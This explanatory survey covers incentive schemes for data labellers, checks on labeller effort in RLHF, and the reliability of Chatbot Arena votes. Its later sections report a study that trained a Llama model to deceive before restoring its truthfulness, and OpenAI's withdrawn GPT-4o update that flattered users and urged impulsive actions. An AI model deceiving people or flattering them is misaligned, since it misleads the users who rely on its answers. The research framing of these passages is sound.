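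Shnayder and colleagues fixed this with a rule called correlated agreement, which counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance. A one and a two already count as a match, so labellers gain nothing by merging them. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and that answers given without looking at the item earn zero on average. A buyer who doesn't know which answers go together can work it out from half of the items and use the result to score the other half, if there are enough items.

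To see how often the problem arises, they examined 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses had given one another's work, covering 104 questions. The condition that Dasgupta and Ghosh's score needs held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. The students were not paid by either rule, so the data show only that the older score would often have been open to abuse.

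Under correlated agreement, a labeller earns the same for "ape" as for "monkey" if both match the same set of answers, and so has no financial reason to tell them apart. Answers overlapped in this way in roughly half of the course questions.

### Whether people find the lazy answers

The proofs show which behaviour pays best, but people may not behave that way. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat*, where people played a repeated online game under peer-prediction payments. The players coordinated on uninformative answers. Most players who did not face these payments told the truth, so the incentive seems to have reduced honesty. Answering honestly took little effort, though, and players could learn from one round to the next, which is harder in a marketplace of strangers.

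Other experiments found mostly honest reports. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of these, by Faltings, Pu and Tran (2014), allowed many possible answers, so participants would have found it harder to settle on the same uninformative one. Yes/no labels lack this protection. In a simulation of agents who gradually adopt better-paid strategies, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes found that honesty was much more stable under rules where it pays more than any other strategy. This supports the newer rules, but simulated agents are weak evidence of how people behave.

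### Shared cues and spot checks

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that someone who makes no effort can only guess. Gao and colleagues argued in 2016 that this assumption leaves out the main danger, that careless labellers may all follow the same cue, as in the first section's example.

Suppose half of the comments are bad and half are long, with no connection between the two. If everyone marks the long ones "bad" and the rest "good", any two labellers agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones. Each scores the difference, 0.50, while careful labellers who are right 90% of the time score 0.32 and have to read the comments. A buyer who sees only the labels can't tell consistent judgements of quality from consistent judgements of length. Gao and colleagues proved that for any rule that uses only the labellers' reports, with no advance knowledge of their statistics, there are situations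 in which everyone would be better off reporting a cue such as length.

The obvious remedy is to add spot checks. Gao and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In both, the buyer checks a random share of the labels and pays for accuracy on those. For the rest, the buyer either pays a flat amount or uses peer prediction. Peer prediction can require more checks than flat pay, even though it adds a second incentive.

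Suppose a correct label earns $2 when the buyer checks it, and unchecked labels earn flat pay. Reading costs the labeller 10 cents and gives the correct label 90% of the time, while the cue is right half the time. Reading then adds 80 cents to the expected pay for a checked label, so it is worth the 10 cents if the buyer checks more than 12.5% of labels, whatever other labellers do.

Now suppose unchecked labels earn $1 per point of Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, and everyone is following the cue. A labeller who starts reading no longer matches the others beyond chance, so she loses 50 cents on every unchecked item. The buyer has to check about 46% of labels before she is better off reading. Even if all the labellers switched to reading together, they would be better off only if the buyer checked at least 29%.

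Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay needs no more checks than any peer-prediction rule of this general kind that they knew of. They counted only the checks and ignored the cost of rewards, because they had in mind students who earn grades or points. They also report that a system with flat rewards and checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years in a large class.

This contradicts Dasgupta and Ghosh, who dismissed random checks as very wasteful. They also proved that if there is even a small chance that someone trustworthy labels each item, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their score. But their proof does not account for shared cues, so who is right depends on whether labellers have one, and they nearly always do when labelling essays, pictures and chatbot answers.

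Shnayder and colleagues replied that a cue is harmless if honest labels score higher than the cue does. In the example, the cue scores higher because everyone reads it identically. If two people who judged by length agreed only 75% of the time, they would score 0.25, less than the 0.32 they would score by reading carefully. At $1 a point the difference is 7 cents, so the buyer would have to pay at least $1.43 a point to cover the 10 cents that careful reading costs. The reply is correct, but it helps only a buyer who knows how well the available cues would score.

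### Filtering out answers copied from a chatbot

If labellers copy their answers from a chatbot, the buyer can easily reproduce that cue by asking a chatbot the same questions. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a scoring rule on this idea in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The buyer sorts the items by the chatbot's answer and applies correlated agreement within each group.

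Suppose half of the items are bad and a model labels 85% of them correctly. Two people who copy the model always agree, so they score 0.50 under the ordinary rule, while two careful people who are each right 90% of the time score 0.32. The result changes if the rule is applied only to the items that the model calls "bad". The copiers say "bad" to all of these, so they agree just as often on unrelated items as on shared ones, and they score 0. The careful pair both say "fine" to many of the items that the model got wrong, and they score 0.16 if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Both pairs get the same scores on the items that the model calls "fine".

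The careful pair's score falls as the model becomes more accurate, to 0.06 when the model is right 95% of the time and 0.013 when it is right 99% of the time. The pattern is the same as in the earlier table, with the model's mistakes as the rare items.

Real chatbots give different answers from run to run, so the buyer's copy won't exactly match a cheater's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and several small ones. Even after they took one set of a model's answers into account, other answers from the same model still resembled one another. That rules out a guarantee against every form of cheating, such as reading an item carefully and then blending one's own view with the AI's. But two people still had more in common with each other than with the AI, as long as the buyer used the same model as the cheaters. This weaker condition is enough to catch people who copy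 outright on some or all items. When the buyer used a different model, much of the resemblance between the AI answers often remained.

They then tried to detect cheaters in real labels, including 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers and Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of 3,459 social media comments. They replaced up to 20% of the labellers with simulated people who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated people who answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

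| What people labelled | Plain agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, grouped by AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping by the AI's answer adds very little to ordinary correlated agreement for the comments, but it adds a lot for the chatbot comparisons, where it also prevents the worst failures. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, the ordinary rule scored 0.43 or lower, so it tended to rank honest people below cheaters. The grouped version scored above 0.77 in nine crowds out of ten.

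The results are promising for preference labels, but the cheaters were simulated and all used the model the buyer had guessed. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also had to treat the original labels as honest, although some of those workers may have used AI themselves. Some real labellers scored below the average cheater, so a buyer who withheld pay from everyone with a low score would punish some innocent people. Nobody was paid by the rule, so the study can't show whether it would make labellers work harder.

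### Bonuses with a cut-off

All the rules so far make honesty pay best on average. But buyers often prefer to pay a fixed bonus to everyone above some score, and a labeller then cares about reaching that score rather than about her average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this breaks the older guarantees. Suppose a labeller does just two items under correlated agreement and wants above all to avoid the lowest possible score. She can get that score only if her two answers differ, so she can rule it out by giving the same answer twice.

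One way to ensure that honesty gives labellers the best chance of passing a cut-off, wherever the buyer sets it, is to turn the score into a lottery, where a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize. But this adds a lot of luck. When labellers are scored on plain agreement over 100 items, the lottery makes the result ten times less sensitive to a labeller's effort, relative to the noise. Splitting the items into batches and holding a lottery for each recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

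Their other solution, enforced agreement, again rewards plain agreement but removes the reason to overuse the common answer. The buyer decides beforehand how many labels of each kind a person may give. If someone gives too many of one kind, the buyer picks the excess at random from those labels and flips them. In the example with one bad comment in ten, careful people mark 18% of comments "bad". If the buyer enforces that share, someone who always says "fine" has 18% of her labels flipped and agrees with a careful partner about 70% of the time, while two careful labellers agree about 82% of the time.

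The full guarantee holds only for yes/no questions and assumes the partner is honest, so labellers who all follow the same cue could still earn well. In simulations based on real labels, but again without paid participants, enforced agreement with a cut-off bonus needed a smaller budget than any of the alternatives to get the same effort.

### Scoring AI models instead of people

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without any help and then after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is the increase:

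score = log(probability after reading A) − log(probability before)

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, A scores log 4, or about 1.4. If the answer leaves the estimate unchanged, A scores 0. The expert can be far weaker than the models it helps to score, because it only has to predict answers, not judge whether they are true.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, which made it less truthful. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert was about one-sixtieth of its size. AI judges did worse than random guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and its advantage grew with the gap.

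A model can be trained on its score directly, so it matters less here whether anyone understands the payment rule. The problem of shared cues remains. The main proof assumes that all the models start from the same expectations, and a second proof replaces this assumption with a large and varied pool. Neither proof deals with models that learned the same false belief from similar training data. Such a belief would help the expert predict the other models' answers, so the expert could earn a good score while being wrong.

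### Use in practice

It is not clear that any large labelling operation pays people by these rules. The ESP game used plain agreement, and the grades that Shnayder and colleagues analysed came from courses without peer-prediction payments. In 2016 they knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in large online courses, although researchers had proposed such courses as one of its main uses.

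## Paid contractors who compare chatbot answers

Contractors who compare chatbot answers supply the preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot with a reward model.

### From choices to a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. Developers usually connect rewards to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

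chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73%.

Training adjusts the rewards until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that labellers made. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities.

Suppose careful people prefer A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. If labellers choose at random on a quarter of the items, they pick A only 79% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of 1.3. Random carelessness therefore shrinks the learned preference for A but doesn't reverse it. Shared cues, such as the authoritative tone mentioned in the first section, do more harm because the reward model learns to favour them.

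### InstructGPT's contractors

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI tested how well applicants spotted potentially harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. It then trained the people it chose, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

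After training on example answers and choices from these few dozen people, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced answers that labellers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The screening test probably measured skill better than effort, since applicants had a strong reason to concentrate during it. Carelessness later on could do a lot of damage, because contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. One careless ranking of nine answers adds 36 unreliable pairwise comparisons to the training data.

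Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group, without the screening test, to see whether other people liked the finished model. Pairs in that group agreed more often, on 77.3%. Agreement can rise when people follow the same cue, as in the first section's example, so the higher figure doesn't show that screening was useless.

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that used a web browser to answer questions, gives more detail about pay and quality checks. Contractors were paid by the hour instead of by the task, which removes the reason to rush but doesn't give anyone a reason to concentrate. The researchers therefore did about 100 comparisons themselves, had all the contractors do the same ones, and tracked how often the judgments matched. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so their habits could have shaped the model.

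### Who compares the answers now

Developers now leave some of the comparing to AI models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how the developer Skywork built the training data for a series of reward models. Skywork began with in-house labellers, and the researchers joined in later. The researchers found AI models faster and more reliable than people on maths and coding questions, because no labeller is an expert in every branch of either. People who used AI to check facts or supply specialist knowledge did better than people who worked without it, by six percentage points on one measure and one point on another. The difference was greatest on objective tasks. But different AI models had their own strong biases, and even trained labellers found some pairs of answers too ambiguous or subjective to judge with confidence.

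In some datasets, AI judges have replaced people altogether. GPT-4 rated the answers to all 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that developers use to train reward models. But Skywork is only one developer, and its methods are weak evidence of how much companies such as OpenAI still use human comparisons. Developers can also collect thumbs-up clicks from users or buy comparisons from specialist suppliers, which the next two sections cover.

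If AI takes over the questions with checkable answers, contractors are left with questions of taste and judgement, where it is hardest for a buyer to tell whether the contractor made an effort.

### Why effort is hard to detect

Careful people often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so a buyer can't assume that most disagreement is error. That assumption works for questions such as whether a photograph shows a cat, because nearly all careful people agree on the answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They reached about 95% only when they discussed the comparisons first. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also found considerable disagreement between people who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, which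 made quality control harder for Scale AI.

This is partly because "better" can mean several things. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

It is hard to tell how carefully labellers worked from an agreement rate of 73%, like that of InstructGPT's contractors. They may all have been careful but disagreed because the questions were contested. The same rate would also arise if careful labellers agreed 90% of the time but each labeller chose at random on a quarter of the items. Removing the labellers who agree least may not help. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports no improvement from doing this.

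Having an expert re-examine some of the labels also works poorly when careful people often disagree. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer the same answer in each pair. A careful labeller then matches a careful expert 82% of the time and a guesser matches 50% of the time, so about ten checks are enough to start telling them apart. If only 60% of careful people prefer the same answer, the careful labeller matches the expert 52% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about 2,500 checks.

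*How Humans Help LLMs* estimated how many checks it would take to separate fully careful labellers from less careful ones with reasonable confidence in four real datasets. In three of them, most comparisons were close, and even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 checks. If a labeller does 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them for each weekly assessment. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

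As the first section explained, the company can't judge a labeller by the finished chatbot either.

### A bonus for passing a test

Liu and colleagues (2025) treat a labeller's care as a hidden number, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, θ is the share of items that the labeller considers properly, and the labeller chooses at random on the rest. In another, θ multiplies the difference between the two answers' rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If that difference is 2, a fully careful labeller (θ = 1) chooses the better answer 88% of the time, compared with 73% when θ is 0.5 and 50% when θ is 0.

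A fully careful labeller would also choose the better answer 73% of the time if the difference in rewards were only 1. The company therefore can't distinguish half-hearted work on a clear pair from careful work on a closer one unless it already knows how close the pair is. Gold questions based on clear pairs avoid this problem.

In the model, the company mixes n gold questions with the ordinary items and estimates θ from the labeller's answers to the gold questions. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The labeller knows the rules and chooses the level of care that best balances expected pay against effort.

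If labellers didn't react to the test, a longer one would quickly make wrong verdicts very rare. Suppose a test with 50 gold questions wrongly fails 1% of good labellers. With 100 questions, the figure would fall to about 0.01%. But labellers do react. When a longer test measures their care more precisely, they need less of a safety margin, so they can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, where bad luck can still cost them the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that if the company wants to hold care at a given level, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to

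1 / √(n log n)

If this rate held exactly, going from 50 to 100 questions would reduce the 1% only to about 0.65%. Halving the uncertainty left at 100 questions would take about 320 questions in total.

Labellers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept this uncertainty, so the company pays them more. The company would do better if it could observe directly how careful they are, and the gap between the two outcomes shrinks at the same slow rate.

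*How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the company can do better by paying for each correct answer instead of setting a pass mark. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of questions halves it, and no other payment rule can shrink it faster. However, Liu and colleagues point out that paying this way gives the company less control over how careful labellers choose to be. With a pass mark, it knows they will aim close to the mark.

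### Choosing gold questions and testing them

Liu and colleagues conclude from their model that gold questions must have highly certain answers, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether a labeller was careful if careful people are evenly split. The questions must also have the same format as ordinary items, so that labellers can't spot them.

To find suitable questions, the researchers ran an existing reward model on the data and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets, the reward model matched the recorded choice on more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs. In one of the six, UltraFeedback, the recorded choices came from GPT-4's ratings, not people's. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the shortlist, and that a company should use between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

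One drawback of requiring certainty is that the most certain questions tend to be the easiest, so labellers can pass with a quick look that would not be enough for a close pair. This makes g, the accuracy of a careless labeller in the first section's inequality, high, so the bonus for correct answers has to be larger.

Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement on Prolific with 90 people. Each person earned £1 for choosing the safer answer in each of nine pairs, plus a 50p bonus for getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and named the answer to select. The researchers measured the quality of people's work on the remaining seven questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

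| Gold questions | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format as the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With the added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good labellers. Their result points that way, but it could easily be chance. Each person answered only seven ordinary questions, so the four-point advantage amounts to about 0.3 of a question per person. Its standard error would be about five points even if the 45 people in each group had split between passing and failing in the most favourable way.

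The experiment also can't show whether a bonus makes people more careful, because everyone in both groups was offered one. It tested whether gold questions can tell careful labellers from careless ones, whereas the theory is about making people more careful.

### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how well a company could measure a labeller's care by repeating items, the test mentioned in the first section. The company compares her answers only with her own earlier ones, so it needs neither experts nor known answers, and it doesn't matter whether other people would have chosen differently.

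The study's model assumes that someone who isn't paying attention tosses a coin each time, so she matches her earlier choice half the time. The main calculations also assume that a careful person changes her answer on 1% of repeated items. Someone who is always careful therefore gives matching answers 99% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of items gives them 89% of the time. Over 50 repeated items, the always careful person should change about one answer at most, and the less careful person about five.

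On these assumptions, repeated items are much more informative than expert checks. For a labeller who is careful on 90% of items, the study's formula implies that one repeated item gives as much information as about seven expert checks if 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, and about 2,700 if only 60% do. With repeated items, the company also needs fewer checks for a bonus to be effective.

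The advantage depends heavily on the assumption that careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will someone who always picks the left-hand one, unless the company swaps the answers the second time. People may also remember their first choice. Gold questions can catch some of this behaviour if the longer or left-hand answer is sometimes clearly wrong, so the two checks work better together.

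Neither of these studies models a labeller who reads both answers carefully but misreports her preference, perhaps to please the company. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) treats effort and honesty as separate choices. It defines three properties that a good payment rule should have and proposes a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which the researchers "hope to prove" has all three. Until they do, the rule is hard to compare with the other methods. Its name suggests that it pays labellers for agreeing with one another. If so, it would have to deal with the shared cues that cause problems for other such rules.

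### Carelessness or unsettled preferences

Checking labellers against themselves works only if careful people rarely change their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled preference to report. It analyses two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

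The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, and they measured each person's inconsistency as the share of that person's pairs that were inconsistent.

By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and it is too high because in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so careful people should have scored them differently. In the other three, both prompts meant the same thing, and a fairer figure is the 17% of people's paired scores there that differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

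When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average harm ratings also rose, because the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points higher than the other half did.

That doesn't show the stricter verdicts were right, and inconsistency may not explain all of the flips. With only a few labels per prompt, removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts. The measure may also favour people who give high ratings. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has almost no room to be 15 points out, unlike someone who uses the middle of the scale.

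To find out why people were inconsistent, the researchers looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases (57%). One labeller, for example, scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and have studied them since Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time.

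In another 14 cases (32%), Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that people had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind at that moment. In four cases, the labeller seemed to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task. In the last case, the person seemed to have a real view that was not yet firm.

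The researchers sorted these cases by judgement, and low effort could explain many of them equally well. Someone who clicks without thinking might also score a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. But attention checks are often easy to recognise, and clear-cut items take little effort. They also point out that inconsistency varied with the prompt's wording and subject, which random clicking would not explain. This is better evidence, but people who were saving effort would also do worst on difficult subjects, because those demand the most thought.

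The study therefore shows that many scores are unstable, but not how much of this comes from carelessness and how much from labellers having no opinion. One way to find out would be to pay some labellers more for careful work and see whether their scores became steadier, since more money should reduce carelessness but can't give people opinions they don't have.

The results may also exaggerate the problem for preference labels, because both datasets used scores. A person's scores can drift up or down without changing which of two answers she prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

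If labellers often have no preference, the obvious remedy is to let them say so. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically. *WebGPT* allowed neutral labels, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that few preference datasets do. The company would have to check these labels too, because "no preference" is the easiest choice for a labeller who hasn't read either answer.

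## Unpaid votes from chatbot users

Chatbot users also produce labels, usually without thinking of it as work. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and developers can train on the clicks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the comparison site from the first section, type their own prompts and vote for one of two anonymous answers or for a tie. The site began at UC Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, and the resulting ranking strongly influences the press and the AI industry.

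Voters earn no money, and they don't build up any standing on the site, unlike the volunteers who rate fact-checks on X.

### What a voter gains by checking

Suppose two chatbots disagree about a fact, and finding out which is right takes three minutes. A voter's only reward for checking is a better chance of the right result, but one vote rarely changes the result, because it is decisive only when the other votes are tied. If 100 other people are each equally likely to vote for either model, they tie about 8% of the time. With 10,000 others, the chance is 0.8%. If each of the 10,000 has a 52% chance of preferring the same model, the chance of a tie falls below three in a million.

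At $12 an hour, three minutes of checking costs a voter 60 cents. If checking raises her chance of picking the right answer from 50% to 100%, and she cares only about the result, the right result must be worth at least $15 to her to justify checking when 100 voters are evenly split. With 10,000 evenly split voters, it must be worth at least $150, and if they lean 52 to 48, about $450,000.

Each vote on a chatbot leaderboard changes the scores only slightly. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,451 points from 54,137 votes, and Claude Opus 4.1, with 1,446 points from 21,340 votes, in joint first place. On this kind of scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that a voter will prefer the higher-scoring model. If Gemini's opponents had been evenly matched with it, reversing one of its votes would have moved its score by about a hundredth of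 a point.

Voters get something whether or not they check the answers. The site reveals the two models' names immediately after each vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote quickly. Some people will check anyway because they need the answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula will probably try it, though perhaps only after voting.

As with contractors, careless voters do the most harm when they share a preference. Suppose everyone who checks the answers picks the correct one, while 60% of the others pick a wrong one because it reads better. The correct answer then wins only if more than one voter in six checks. If fewer do, collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

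### The case for free votes

Unpaid voting has the advantage of scale. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes so far. With that many votes, errors from random carelessness largely average out, and the site can compare far more models than a team of contractors could.

Visitors also ask real questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes the site, accepts that academic multiple-choice tests fail to reflect how people use chatbots, and that a site where users ask new questions every day can keep up with the models. Visitors also know what they wanted from their questions, whereas a contractor often has to guess what a stranger wanted.

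Visitors also have little reason to misreport what they like, because they have no employer to please and no wages to lose. A contractor, however, may choose the answer she thinks the company prefers, especially if her pay depends on matching its gold questions.

For many requests, whether the user likes the answer is the right thing to measure. Someone who asks for a birthday poem mostly needs one she likes. According to its *How It Works*, Arena asks voters only to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The votes become misleading when people read the ranking as a list of which models are most often correct.

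That misreading can spread to other tests. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) points out that the developers of popular automatic benchmarks cite a high correlation with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their benchmarks work. A benchmark that copied the voters' taste perfectly would correlate very highly with Chatbot Arena, even when the voters had preferred wrong answers.

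### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, because the update made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model gives answers that win people's approval instead of better answers, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

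OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 2 on the main signal and 3 on clicks. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 2.6 to 2.2. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still favours frankness.

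The clicks may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It called this an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved without the click signal. It also said clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch found no problems, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results from users and launched it anyway.

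The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. OpenAI judged the trial's results by clicks, side-by-side preferences and how people used the model. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well on all three. The testers at least judged the model on a different basis, although none had explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

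Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try models early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on clicks. Measuring long-term satisfaction might catch flattery that people tire of, but a user can also stay satisfied for a long time with a wrong answer she never checks.

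### How much careless votes move the ranking

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of careless voting on a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the existing votes as correct, replaced a share of them with random ones and recalculated the ranking. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
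| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

Two of the three models moved five places when 10% of the votes were random. But Llama-2-13b fell two places when 5% were random and then rose well above its original rank at 10%, which looks more like chance than a steady effect of careless voting. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so their scores were already uncertain. A model with tens of thousands of votes should move much less. The experiment gives more reason to doubt small differences in rank than to doubt the ranking as a whole.

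Nobody knows what share of votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues found no study of how ordinary visitors behave, and careless votes are hard to identify because careful people disagree too. They asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately, yet their agreement never exceeded a kappa of 0.27. In five of the 20 comparisons, they agreed less often than expected by chance.

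Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This needs many votes from each person, so it can't identify a careless visitor who votes only twice. They also suggest asking voters for reasons. That would discourage careless votes, but it would make voting slower for unpaid users, and many might stop. Some people may also vote dishonestly to promote a particular model.

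### Private tests and unequal exposure

Even if every vote were careful, the ranking would still depend on which models people saw and which scores the site published. Singh and colleagues examined records of two million comparisons and found that large companies had an advantage in both. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations to AI developers.

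Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the main site. Google tested ten in the same period. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best one, so some of its lead would be luck. With 3,000 votes per version, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 13 points too high on average.

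Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues used simulation to estimate it at about 50 points for testing 20 versions in one part of their paper and about 100 points for testing ten in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

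Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck. If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by choosing the one that voters like best, and new votes won't remove that gain. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the model best suited to the site's voters.

Llama 4 shows why they worry. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to people, and the site said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted on Willison's AI blog, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg later said that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower (Willison, 2025).

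Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from the site. Increasing this data from none to 70% of the training mixture raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. But it does suggest that a model can learn the style of answer that wins such comparisons without improving much at anything else.

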